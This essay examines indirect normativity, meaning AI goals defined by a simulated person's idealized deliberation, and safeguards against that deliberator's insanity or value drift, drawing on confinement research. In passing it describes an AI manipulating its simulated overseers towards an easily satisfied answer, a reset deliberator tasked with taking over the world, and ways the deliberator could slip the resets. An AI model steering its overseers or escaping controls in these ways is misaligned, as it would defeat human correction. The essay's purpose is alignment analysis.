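# Safeguards against insanity and value drift in simulated deliberation

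## What is a simulated deliberator, and what could go wrong inside it?

Indirect normativity is an approach to choosing the goals of an artificial intelligence. The designers describe a process that would find the right values, rather than listing the values themselves, and the AI takes as its goal whatever that process would produce. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Superintelligence 14*, part of a reading guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the idea as specifying a way to specify what we value.

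In some of these proposals, the process is one person thinking. This person, the simulated deliberator, exists as a computer model or a mathematical definition, in an imagined setting with ample time and computing power. Their final conclusions fix the AI's goal. The deliberator might go insane along the way, or slowly come to want things they would not have wanted at the start. Either change could alter their conclusions, and therefore the AI's goal.

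### Why define a goal by a process

A complete list of values is hard to write, and making any list permanent is dangerous. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves. The list includes life, consciousness, health, happiness and 25 further items, and it is certainly still incomplete. The article also gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle, a goal that a fixed list would have imposed on their descendants.

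The article's subject, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for avoiding the trap. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. It would act only where most people, improved in these ways, would want the same thing. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, for example, but they wouldn't have to agree on pizza toppings. Similarly, if a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they could see what was there. CEV specifies the ways a mind should improve but not how to compute the result, and Arbital acknowledges that even a phrase like "know more" looks complicated and value-laden.

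Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, starts from a single person. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from his blog on AI control, Christiano supposes that a utility function could probably describe his preferences. Such a function gives every possible world a number, higher for better worlds. But it is unlikely to have a simple specification, and he does not know it anyway. So he defines it by pointing to a later judgement:

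U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection

A powerful AI would then pick the action with the highest expected U, without needing to know U exactly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI is considering whether to drain a wetland. It gives an 80 percent chance that Christiano, after reflection, would rate the result at 0.9, and a 20 percent chance that he would rate it at zero, so the expected value is 0.72. If leaving the wetland alone were certain to score 0.75, the AI would leave it alone. Christiano expects this uncertainty to keep the AI's behaviour sensible until the answer is clearer.

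He also suggests rating actions instead of worlds, partly to limit drift. Worlds are so large and complex that judging them might take very long thought, and might turn the judges into "very different people than we are today". Rating actions reduces the need for such long reflection but doesn't remove it, because the reflection must still be at least as wise as the AI whose choices it guides.

### The 2012 formalization, step by step

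The phrase "an idealized process of reflection" is too vague for a program to use. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to specify the process precisely.

The definition starts with high-resolution data about one real person and picks out the simplest system that would match the data, as *Superintelligence 21*, a later part of the same reading guide, describes it. Choosing the simplest matters because infinitely many systems fit any finite set of measurements, and most of them would behave absurdly in situations that nobody measured. The result is a mathematical object, H, that specifies how this person would respond to whatever they see and hear.

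The definition then connects H to T, an idealized computer with unlimited power. According to the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the short post in which Christiano announced the essay, T could be defined as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or as a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. With such a machine, the person can make copies of themselves, build a community to work with, or simulate whole worlds.

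At the end, the person gives an answer, and the AI adopts it. *Superintelligence 21* describes the answer as the person's report of their own value function. In the discussion, Christiano described a simpler version, in which the process returns a single number and the AI tries to make that number high. The AI can affect the number even though the program is fixed, because the people inside can use their unlimited computer to simulate the AI, watch what it does and set the number accordingly. An AI that understands this has reason to act in ways they would approve of.

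One commenter worried that this might let the AI steer the simulated people towards an answer that is easy to satisfy, and thought it a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole. The reply was that the simulated people should not let the AI into their deliberation until they are powerful enough to control it. That may be right, but they would then have to make one more decision that requires sound judgement.

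In the abstract, Christiano writes that he does not think his proposal adequately solves the problem of controlling AI. To his knowledge, it was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, which requires that an AI pursuing the goal without any caveats would not obviously bring about something terrible. He put it more bluntly in the announcement, writing, "You wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out". He still thought a precise proposal was useful because it lets people state their objections precisely. He also argued that people facing a possible catastrophe should put their effort into surviving it and delegate what philosophy they can to someone with more time.

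*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critical post from the same period, objected to this delegation. It proposed that researchers work out the human decision procedure from neuroscience, idealize it by its own criteria, and give the AI the result. It argued that Christiano's essay formalizes only how to outsource that work safely to simulated humans. This description is fair, and Christiano probably wouldn't have denied it. Because his definition delegates the work, it contains no theory of how values ought to improve. The deliberator has to supply one, whatever their mental state is by then.

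### A deliberation that nobody can interrupt

No one could build the unlimited computer, but the proposal doesn't need it, because the AI only has to reason about what the program would output. Mathematicians often reason this way. For example, they know that 3 raised to the power of a googol is odd, even though no one will ever write the number out.

It is less clear whether an AI could predict a human mind this way. Christiano hoped that an AI as capable as its designers could repeat their reasoning, and so avoid things like torture that they already expect the deliberator to condemn. A commenter under *Formalizing value extrapolation* challenged this by imagining that the brain data in the definition were replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short string from which no practical computation can recover the original data. The definition permits unlimited search, so it still picks out the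 same person. People who know whose brain it is can still guess that this person condemns torture, while an AI working from the formula alone cannot. The AI might borrow people's models of one another, or ask them, but the commenter doubted that it could frame a useful question before it had a usable model of a human. The objection does not refute the proposal, but it shows that the AI would need knowledge of people from outside the formula.

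A supervisor in an ordinary experiment can step in when a volunteer falls ill, but no one is watching the simulated deliberator. The definition determines the entire deliberation, and the designers can only try to foresee how it will go. They also can't count on correcting the AI afterwards, since one participant in the discussion assumed that it would go on optimizing for the program's output forever. So the designers must write every check into the definition beforehand, or the deliberator must invent it during the deliberation.

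For example, suppose the deliberator starts a program that never finishes and the terminal hangs. A reader pointed out that on a real computer you can kill the frozen program and start again. To allow that here, the definition has to specify when a program has run too long. It could set a limit of, say, a million years, but a reply in the thread explained that the deliberator should eventually be free to run computations of any length, which no fixed limit allows.

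Commenters disagreed about how much to settle in advance. One warned against elaborate structure because nobody yet knows how to do the philosophical research the deliberator is there for, and wanted the designers to concentrate on safeguards that keep the research healthy. Another thought the proposal left far too much to the person inside, who would have to create simulated colleagues, organize them into a productive society, and keep both the society's values and their own from drifting. The second worry seems stronger. A deliberator who designs a check after fifty years of thought may already have changed in the way the check should catch, which is a reason to have at least some crude protection in place from the first day.

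### Insanity, value drift and learning

One commenter in the discussion asked readers to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and made to spend the rest of their lives on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. They might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulated copy of them would feel the same. The commenter saw no easy fix, because entertainment might distract the simulated person or change their values, and a promise to end the simulation once they answered would make them dwell on their own death.

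Christiano replied that it was wrong to picture a box, because a person with unlimited computing power would probably start by making themselves an extremely pleasant place to work and finding company. The commenter still worried that early choices about the surroundings would shape all the later ones, and that comfort carried its own risks, since someone might create an attractive companion, go on to purer and purer pleasures, and put off the task forever.

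These stories mix up different kinds of change. As Arbital puts it, "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement." Insanity here means a breakdown in the deliberator's ability to reason, by standards the person accepted at the start. Value drift is a change in the deliberator's values that does not come from good reasons or better information. Learning also changes values, but it is the purpose of the deliberation.

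Suppose a deliberator named Ruth starts out believing that insect welfare doesn't matter at all and ends by reporting that it matters enormously. Here are three ways that could happen.

- **Insanity.** After decades alone, Ruth believes that a beetle in her simulated garden is sending her instructions. At the start she kept a log to catch contradictions in her own thinking. It is now full of them, and she no longer cares.
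- **Value drift.** Ruth takes up beekeeping for company, and so do the copies she has made of herself. They praise one another's hives for a century, until harming a bee seems monstrous to all of them. Her memory and logic are perfect, but she can offer no argument that she would once have accepted.
- **Learning.** Ruth simulates insect nervous systems in full detail and finds strong evidence that insects feel pain. She has always held that pain matters wherever it occurs, and she applies the rule.

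An AI that looked only at Ruth's final answer would receive the same goal in every case. A test of her reasoning would flag the woman with the beetle but not the beekeeper. A comparison with Ruth's original values would flag every case, including the one where she has learned something.

Real proposals would also produce cases that are harder to classify. Christiano himself noted that a person who finds apparently infinitely powerful computers at their disposal will soon realize that they are in a hypothetical situation. He expected his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people to change at that point. The change looks like learning, because the discovery is true and the person may reason from it without error, but the people who set up the deliberation could still be appalled by where it leads. Another commenter asked what would happen if the right values turned out to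 be largely selfish. The simulated people would presumably realize this and direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans who built it.

Four devices are meant to guard against insanity and drift. Most of them depend on a definition's ability to save, copy or restore a person. A scheduled reset returns the deliberator to a checkpoint, a saved earlier state, after a fixed time, whether or not anything seems wrong. In review by fresh copies, new runs of the deliberator review the work of older runs. The new runs start from the original saved state (the baseline) and have none of the older runs' experiences. Drift detection compares the deliberator's current values with the baseline, and an alarm can trigger a rollback to an earlier checkpoint. A stopping rule, set before the deliberation begins, determines when it ends and what counts as its answer.

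## Would a person left to think in a simulation go mad or change their values?

The importance of these safeguards depends on how often a deliberator would go mad or change their values without them. Nobody has run such a deliberation, so predictions rely on arguments and on evidence from people in places that resemble the simulation in some respects, such as prison cells, mock spacecraft and Antarctic stations in winter.

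### Ten theorems or ten thousand years

Some AI safety proposals hand a hard decision to an idealized version of the designer who has had, say, ten thousand years to think. In *Would I think for ten thousand years?*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong says he has heard such proposals defended on the grounds that designing a safe AI takes a lot of thinking anyway, so a copy of the designer may as well do some of it. Armstrong objects that "more thinking" can mean solving a particular problem or changing your values, and that the second is far more dangerous.

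Armstrong thinks it would be fairly safe for ten copies of him to spend a subjective week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample. At the other extreme, one copy could think about morality for ten thousand years, after which the AI does whatever the copy would do. He thinks value drift would be very likely in that case.

For the cases in between, he suggests considering how long the person thinks, what kind of problem they are working on, and the bandwidth of the output, meaning how much information comes back. He doesn't explain why these matter, but the reasons are fairly clear. A longer deliberation leaves more time for change. Working on a theorem gives people little cause to revise their values, and others can check a proof line by line even if its author has gone mad. A yes or no conveys much less of the thinker's altered outlook than a complete account of what is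 good.

Christiano's 2012 proposal does badly on every count. It gives the simulated people unlimited time to decide what to value, and their output is a whole value function. Even the version that returns a single number restricts the output less than it seems to, because the people in the simulation can watch the AI before they choose the number.

We can't fix the second factor simply by choosing a safer problem. One commenter under Armstrong's post worried less about a copy who spent ten thousand years on a single question than about one who "lived life generally", but made an exception for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, because there the commenter wanted the copy's values to change somehow. A deliberator whose task is to find out what to value is always in that position. The same commenter pointed out that stopping early also has a drawback,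 since you then act on less thought.

In the discussion, Armstrong compared the simulation to locking AI safety researchers in an isolated house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with. He thought everyone would spot the flaws in that plan, but that people become more accepting once the house is a simulation, even though a simulation would probably be stranger to live in. Researchers today work in many institutions with different approaches, and they get feedback from colleagues and the world around them. Most simulation plans remove all of that. Armstrong also wasn't sure how he would react to knowing that his emotions and tiredness could be manipulated. He thought the project could succeed, but only with careful planning by, at minimum, "a lot of psychologists and some anthropologists".

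Wei Dai, another participant, expected a person thinking alone for even a few years to go crazy. Dai and Armstrong disagreed about how many safeguards the people inside could work out for themselves. Dai thought somebody would have to settle the social arrangements first: who goes in, how they deal with one another, and how they reach an answer if they disagree. A bad start could spoil the group before it had time to repair itself. Dai also argued that the real world may soon become so strange that a well-made virtual one would cause less value drift.

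Another commenter expected one person in a crude virtual landscape to go mad from sensory deprivation, but thought a well-made simulation would probably be safe for a few years. In the commenter's example, an AI copies a pleasant town, with food in the shops, water in the pipes and no need for maintenance. The research team lives and works there with friends and family, at least 30 people and ideally a few hundred. The commenter considered any plan dangerous if it has people thinking for much longer than a present human lifetime.

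### An accurate copy of a fragile mind

A simulated person might also behave differently from the original because the model of their brain is slightly wrong. *Human Minds are Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that small physical changes to a brain can transform someone's behaviour. LSD can convince a person that they can fly, and damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can alter their moral judgements. Some of the post's examples are overstated, and a commenter noted that nobody can predict very well how brain damage will affect an individual, but the argument requires only that a slightly wrong brain can produce a very different person. If so, specifying a brain that keeps behaving like the original may be as hard as specifying values directly.

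Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because the more their behaviour depends on the details of their brain, the faster observation eliminates models with the wrong details. Suppose one candidate model of Ruth, the deliberator who began by dismissing insect welfare, has a small fault in the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions. The model predicts that she laughs at her aunt's funeral, but recordings show that she cried, so the definition rejects the model.

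This answers the objection for errors that show up in the data, but a slow error might not show up. Suppose, for illustration, that the recordings cover one year and that a faulty model of Ruth becomes 0.1 percent more anxious every year. The recordings wouldn't reveal the difference, but after a thousand years the simulated Ruth would be about 2.7 times as anxious as she should be. The definition's preference for simple models might still exclude such a fault.

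The reply also doesn't help if the real person would break down. If Ruth would go mad after thirty years alone, an accurate simulation of her would too. Normal ageing causes a similar problem, because an accurate simulation of a brain would eventually become a simulation of an old brain. The designers would have to switch ageing off, and from then on they would be relying on a model of a 300-year-old woman in perfect health, which nobody has ever observed.

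Even that might not keep her mind flexible. A commenter under Armstrong's post worried less about values drifting than about values hardening. The commenter wrote that some people form their values when young and end up with a rigid system that has lost touch with reality. The commenter blamed habits of thought as well as ageing cells, so a brain that never aged might still become rigid. A deliberator in this state could be sane and pass any comparison with their original values, despite having stopped learning centuries ago.

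The economist Eli Dourado argues in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* that emulations, human brains copied neuron by neuron into a computer, would "almost certainly go insane" because of their surroundings. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who expects the first human-level AI to consist of emulations. Dourado argues that human minds evolved for life as hunter-gatherers and already fare badly in the modern industrial environment. By his figures, 15 percent of people in developed countries are severely depressed. He thinks living without a body would be a much bigger change. Programmers could simulate sunlight, exercise and a good diet, but they might miss thousands of factors for every one they thought of.

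The worry about missing factors is reasonable, because nobody knows everything a brain needs, but the conclusion is too strong. By Dourado's own figures, 85 percent of people are not severely depressed after an enormous change of environment. A definition that can supply an unlimited computer can also give the simulated person a body and a town, although simulating these in detail makes the definition longer and adds places for mistakes.

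### What solitary confinement does to people

Prisoners in solitary confinement are a rough counterpart to Wei Dai's lone thinker. They usually spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell with very little company, and researchers have argued for decades about how this affects them.

The best-known study to find little harm from isolation is *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010), which followed 270 male prisoners in Colorado for a year. Some lived in single cells for about 23 hours a day, some in the general prison population, and some in a psychiatric prison. Roughly every three months, the men filled in questionnaires covering eight areas, including psychosis and cognitive impairment, the two closest to insanity in the sense used here. Every group improved early on and then stayed about level, although the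 researchers had expected the isolated men to deteriorate, and those with mental illness to deteriorate fastest. The isolated men had more symptoms than the general public, but they already had them when they entered isolation.

Stuart Grassian, a psychiatrist who has testified in many lawsuits over solitary confinement, argued in *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* (2010) that the study's questionnaires were worthless. He wrote that prisoners have good reasons to hide weakness, especially from a study they believe is about how well they are adjusting to prison. He pointed to the prison's own records, which listed 37 psychiatric crises among 59 mentally ill men in isolation (about 0.63 per man) and 3 among 33 mentally ill men in the general population (about 0.09 per man).

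Maureen O'Keefe answered her critics in *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (National Institute of Justice, 2017). She wrote that the men did report a great deal of distress and that their answers were consistent across tests. She argued that the crisis count was too inclusive because it treated a clinician's mention of past hallucinations as a new psychotic symptom, and that one man with a long history of self-harm accounted for many episodes. By the same measure, she wrote, the psychiatric prison would have looked about twice as harmful as isolation. She also conceded that some men moved between isolation and the general population during the study, that the staff ratings added little, and that the results might not hold in harsher prisons. A member of the study's advisory committee, writing for Human Rights Watch (2011), defended the researchers' good faith.

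O'Keefe's reply weakens the crisis figures, but the timing of the first test is another problem. By the study's figures, the men had already spent an average of 30 days in segregation when they took it. If isolation does most of its damage in the first weeks, the test may have come too late to detect it.

In *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020) tried to limit the effect of the Colorado study's flaws by using only its first three months of data, which mostly reflect time in punishment cells. They pooled five studies with 4,517 prisoners and found that those who had been in solitary had symptoms 0.45 standard deviations worse than those who had not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prisoner who had been in solitary was worse off than about two-thirds of those who had not. One large study in their review found that former prisoners who had been in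 solitary were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide within a year of release, after adjustment for several other differences.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on solitary confinement used as punishment, and found more distress, self-harm and psychiatric symptoms there than in the general prison population. But much of this evidence compares different people at one moment, and the same review found that prisoners with mental disorders are more likely to be placed in such confinement. *Change in Severity of Mental Disorder for Individuals in Custody* (Jones, Maheandiran and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by following the same 2,288 prisoners in British Columbia over time, using health staff's ratings on a seven-point scale instead of questionnaires.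 Over stays with a median of ten days, the ratings improved in 24.6 percent of cases, stayed the same in 60.3 percent and worsened in 15.1 percent.

In the Canadian study, people with few or no symptoms at the start tended to get slowly worse, while those with serious symptoms improved at first. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who starts at 1 on a symptom scale from 1 to 7 has no room to improve. The overall average improved slightly, but this pattern is a reason not to take comfort from that when the deliberator starts out healthy.

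Solitary confinement probably harms many people, but most of them can still reason after months of it. Wei Dai's "few years" is longer than the period these studies measured. The Colorado men stayed in isolation for two years on average, but the researchers tested them for only one.

### Small crews shut in together

A deliberator with company would be more like a member of an expedition. In the Mars-500 experiment, six healthy men with backgrounds similar to astronauts' spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, with delayed communications and a simulated landing halfway through. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) describes weekly tests of the crew's mood and alertness.

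The men differed a lot. One reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of weeks, though they were usually slight. Another developed lasting insomnia and often had lapses of attention. Two showed no disturbance at all. On a scale from 0 to 100, the crew's average confusion score rose from 4.6 in the first quarter of the mission to 7.7 in the last, and their average depression score rose from 1.5 to 2.8. Both increases were statistically significant, but the scores remained very low. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, which compares Mars-500 with a later experiment, notes that all six men finished without major health problems.

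The crew's mood also depended on what lay ahead. According to *During the Long Way to Mars*, whose first author was a member of the crew, the men were enthusiastic for two or three months, then became bored and low, and recovered as the landing approached. Afterwards they had nothing new to look forward to, and when they thought about how much of the mission remained, they found it hard to calm down and sleep. These men knew when they would get out, but a person deliberating for ten thousand years might have no end date, or one too distant to be any comfort.

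Research on Antarctic winters shows a similar pattern in more people. A study cited in *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, a paper on Japanese expeditions, found psychiatric disorders in 5.2 percent of people during long stays. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, a 2026 review, reports clinically significant mood disturbance in a substantial minority and warns that monthly checks can miss short episodes.

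Relationships seem to suffer more than reason does. In *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, a study of Antarctic crews, standard scores for depression and anxiety hardly changed over the winter, although a separate mood test showed rising tension and anger. The share of people who called their team at least moderately cohesive fell from 96.3 percent in the first month to 58.3 percent by September, while the share who reported at least moderate personal conflict rose from 29.6 to 73.0 percent. A group of deliberators could therefore stay sane and still be on bad terms when they have to agree on an answer.

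Some evidence supports the virtual town. Psychological problems are rare at Maitri, an Indian Antarctic station, and *Reasons for medical consultation among members of the Indian Scientific Expeditions* suggests that good recreation facilities may be the reason. The station has games, books, films and a shared place of worship. This explanation is only a guess, and the screening of expedition members before departure could also explain why problems are rare, but it fits the idea that ordinary comforts help.

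### Would their values change?

Few studies have measured values in confinement, and they are small and short. *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015) tracked the personal values of the Mars-500 crew. *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* (Ma, Sandal and colleagues) did the same for a group that spent 180 days in a sealed habitat, and *Personal Values Among Crew Members During Long-Duration Space Missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2024) did so for twelve people on the International Space Station. Studies of this length can't detect a change that takes twenty years. A changed questionnaire score also wouldn't show whether the person had a good reason to change, which is what separates learning from drift.

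Ordinary life provides evidence over longer periods. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, a post on the EA Forum, gives one observer's informal tally of people who had committed themselves to altruistic work. About half had drifted away within five years, and most of those the observer spoke to had been very confident that they wouldn't. The tally is mostly based on what people did, so those counted as drifting away may include some who kept their values but ran out of money or energy.

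Their misplaced confidence fits a wider pattern. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end of history illusion" in surveys of more than 19,000 adults. At every age, people reported more change in their personality, values and tastes over the past ten years than they expected over the next ten. People may overestimate how much they changed in the past, so the surveys don't prove that they will change as much as they say they have. But the surveys are a reason to discount a deliberator's initial assurance that their values will still be sound after a thousand years of thought.

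The causes of drift in the EA Forum tally were mostly life changes, such as leaving university, moving to another city, marrying or having children. A person deliberating alone with a computer would go through none of these, but one living in a virtual town might go through all of them several times, among neighbours who were also changing.

Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* suggests how the norms of such a town could drift. He argues that a society's norms stay healthy when many cultures exist and the ones with bad norms fail. Modern cultures change faster than older ones did, resemble each other more and rarely fail, so their norms drift. Digital minds modeled on us would inherit this tendency. Hanson expects fierce competition to limit the drift somewhat, because digital minds could multiply until wages fell to subsistence level.

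Hanson uses "drift" to mean movement away from norms that help a culture survive, which is not quite value drift as defined here, since a town might abandon a useful norm for good moral reasons. But his mechanism still applies, because a town of 300 people with free food and no neighbours has no competition, and nothing goes wrong when it adopts a foolish norm. The companionship that keeps the deliberators sane could also make their values drift together, as it did with Ruth and her fellow beekeepers.

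### From months to millennia

Ten thousand years is about 7,000 times as long as the Mars-500 mission, and even a very small yearly risk of a breakdown adds up over that time. If the risk is the same every year, whatever has happened before, it must be no more than about 1 in 95,000 for a deliberator to have a 90 percent chance of getting through ten thousand years without a breakdown.

No study of isolation comes close to measuring a risk that small. The six Mars-500 men spent a combined 8.5 years or so in confinement. If none of them broke down, the true risk could still be as high as 30 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If each Antarctic stay counted as one year and the risk never changed, the Antarctic figure of 5.2 percent would mean that half of all deliberators would have had a psychiatric disorder within 13 years, and more than 99 percent within a century.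 But most of those disorders are not insanity in the sense used here, and people recover from many of them.

The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. People who adapt in the first year may be safe for a long time, as the Colorado results hint. Or damage may build up slowly and appear only after 150 years, an age no human has reached. A constant rate of value drift is doubtful too. If half of the remaining altruists left every five years, only 1 in 1,024 would be left after fifty years, but most of the upheavals in that tally happened in early adulthood and could become rarer later.

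Prisoners are confined against their will, often with an existing illness, whereas a deliberator in a simulation could have good health, friends and pleasant work. However, every crew in these studies had a world to return to, and a deliberator might not. The evidence is most useful for deliberations of a few months or years, and it suggests that carefully chosen people in decent surroundings would usually stay sane for that long, although they might quarrel. It gives no reason to trust the same people after five hundred years, so the obvious precaution is to keep each stretch of thinking short.

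## Can resetting the deliberator to an earlier state stop drift?

A reset keeps each stretch of thinking short without ending the deliberation. When the time is up, the person returns to a checkpoint and begins again, with nothing from earlier runs except the notes. This erases whatever happened in the person's head during the run. Most of the problems with resets come from the notes that remain.

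### Copies that last an hour

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how resets might be used on emulations, the software copies of brains that Dourado expected to go insane. The first use is to raise productivity. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short job came up. When the copy finished, the employer would delete it and give the computing power to a new one. This suits jobs that take less than an hour or so. If a job needed preparation, one copy could study the background first, and the employer could then save its state and start further copies from there.

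The same procedure could keep values fixed. Every copy starts with the motives and loyalties of the saved state, which testers could check through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Experience might still change a copy, so each one would consent to deletion after a limited time. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves in this way. A government could staff its police with copies of one trusted officer and replace each copy after a short period of work. Because a reset preserves whatever values the saved state has, the government could use these police to uphold a liberal constitution or to run a permanent dictatorship.

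Resets also make testing more informative. Every run starts in the same state and lasts an hour, so a tester who watches a thousand copies for an hour each sees behavior much like that of later runs. Nobody could test a ten-thousand-year run this way. If the deliberator exists only as a definition, the designers can at least watch the real person for an hour or a week before writing the definition.

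The arithmetic also seems to favor resets. Ten thousand years contain about 88 million hours. If the chance of a breakdown is one in a million per hour, a person who deliberates without resets has practically no chance of finishing sane. With hourly resets, about 88 of the hours go wrong, but the damage in each stops when the hour ends, as long as nothing harmful gets into the notes.

Armstrong, who doubted that he could safely think about morality for ten thousand years, has also sketched a reset scheme. A brilliant scientist with excellent ethics, a "Gandhi-Einstein", is uploaded to a computer and run at enormous speed. Their task is to make the world safe, even if that means taking it over. After every subjective hour, they are reset to their initial state. They can leave any information they like for the next hour, but only as a virtual book or library.

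One reader asked how anyone could know that an hour is short enough. The reply was that nobody can be certain, but an hour leaves far less time for drift than a thousand years, and experience suggests that stable, thoughtful people in calm surroundings seldom change their values in an hour. That seems right, but experience of people in calm surroundings doesn't cover someone who has just learned from a book that they are taking over the world.

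### Lost perspective and ways out

Another reader worried about isolating a researcher from other researchers, since so much good academic work depends on hearing several points of view. Resetting a whole community together would at least give the researcher company. But people who forget everything each hour can't have the sort of argument in which someone thinks it over for a few days and then concedes a point.

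Some learning is also hard to write down. Ruth, the deliberator who started out indifferent to insects, can leave a note that the evidence for insect pain is strong, but she can't so easily pass on what a year of nursing a dying friend would teach her about illness. An hourly reset prevents that kind of learning along with the drift. Someone suggested editing her memory instead, so that she keeps the useful parts. The editor would have to know which memories cause drift, and someone with that knowledge would have little need for resets.

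The deliberator might also try to escape. Even a Gandhi might come to dislike the arrangement and use the book to pass on a plan for ending it. The usual reply is to start with someone who is willing to be reset, since their willingness should last at least an hour. This helps, because each new copy has to be persuaded of the plan again. But the book survives each reset, and someone who agrees to the resets when it is empty may not agree after reading what earlier copies wrote. Over 88 million hours, even a very unlikely change of heart has many chances to occur.

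The deliberator in Christiano's 2012 proposal exists only in a definition, so nobody enforces the resets whom she could trick. But the proposal also gives her an unlimited computer, which offers an easier way around them. If Ruth is reset every hour, she could use the fifth minute to start a simulation of herself that runs for a million years without a reset, then read its conclusions in the sixth. She wouldn't need bad intentions, because this is the obvious way to get a lot done in an hour. To make hourly resets effective, the designers would have to restrict what she may simulate, which would remove much of the benefit of giving her the computer.

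### Does a reset kill someone?

Some readers thought Armstrong's scheme amounted to mass murder. One of them found it immoral and would consider it only if everyone else's life were at stake.

Shulman gives reasons why an emulation might see it differently. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than being the same person. In Parfit's best-known example, a teletransporter destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. On the view that the person survives, deleting an emulation and starting a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a wild party. Other emulations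 might think of deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might accept death for a country.

The survey doesn't quite fit the case, because the teletransporter preserves every memory and a reset destroys the latest ones. The comparison with the party also weakens as the interval grows. Losing an hour is minor, but a Ruth who returns to her baseline after thirty years loses a marriage, most of her friends and everything she worked out in that time. Longer intervals mean fewer deletions (there would be about 520,000 in ten thousand years with weekly resets), but each one removes more.

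If the definition specifies Ruth but nobody runs her, there is no one to delete. The AI only has to predict what she would have written, and whether this raises a moral problem depends on how it makes the prediction. Reasoning about Ruth in general terms, as her sister might, does her no harm, but simulating her in full detail may create the person who was supposed to stay hypothetical, perhaps millions of times. The definition determines the answer but not the method the AI uses to find it, so the designers would have to deal with this problem separately.

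The deliberator's feelings about resets matter even if she never exists. The AI's goal is defined by what she would write if she expected to vanish within the hour, so if that prospect would make her bitter or reckless, the goal will reflect it. One reader who was ready to volunteer wanted some shorter trial runs first. Another proposed choosing someone enlightened in the Buddhist sense, who had already come to terms with impermanence.

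### Thirty pages fill the hour

Suppose each run adds one page to the book, and a page takes two minutes to read. The first copy has nothing to read, so it can spend the whole hour on new thought. The sixteenth spends half its hour reading 15 pages. After 30 runs the book has 30 pages, and the next copy is reset just as it finishes reading them. Ignoring writing time, the chain produces 15.5 hours of new thought in total, and no later copy can add more.

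Longer intervals between resets help, but they still leave the chain far short of ten thousand years of thought. If the deliberator works a 40-hour week between resets and still writes one page per hour, each run adds 40 pages, which take 80 minutes to read. After 30 rounds, reading the accumulated pages takes the whole week. By then the chain has done 15.5 working weeks of thinking.

Ought's *progress update* (2018) describes something similar, a web app called Relay that the research organization built to study how a group can divide up a piece of thinking. Participants took turns changing a shared workspace, each with a strict time limit, such as ten minutes, and could leave information for whoever came next. One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took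 all ten minutes. Participants made the most progress when someone before them had left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The teams found the problems hard, and an observer couldn't tell whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software, so the experiments leave open how much a relay can achieve. They still show that the reading problem is real. It would probably be worse in moral philosophy, where few questions can be split into ten-minute tasks whose results the next person can use without understanding the rest.

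Someone eventually has to summarize the book. If it can never exceed ten pages, reading it takes 20 minutes and each later copy has up to 40 minutes for work, however long the chain becomes. But after a thousand rounds the copies have written a thousand pages, and whoever writes the summary chooses what goes into the ten that are kept.

Suppose the 212th Ruth finds an argument that insects matter enormously, and the 230th finds a flaw in it. The 260th, short of space, cuts the flaw because it is technical but keeps the more striking argument. Every later Ruth then starts from a book that treats the question as settled. Each Ruth is sane and returns to the baseline on schedule, yet the chain's values have changed for no good reason. A preference too slight to notice in one summary can affect what is kept in hundreds of them.

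Keeping the old pages in an archive would help, since a suspicious copy could look up what the 230th Ruth wrote. But she would need a reason to be suspicious, and in an hour she can read only 30 of the thousand pages.

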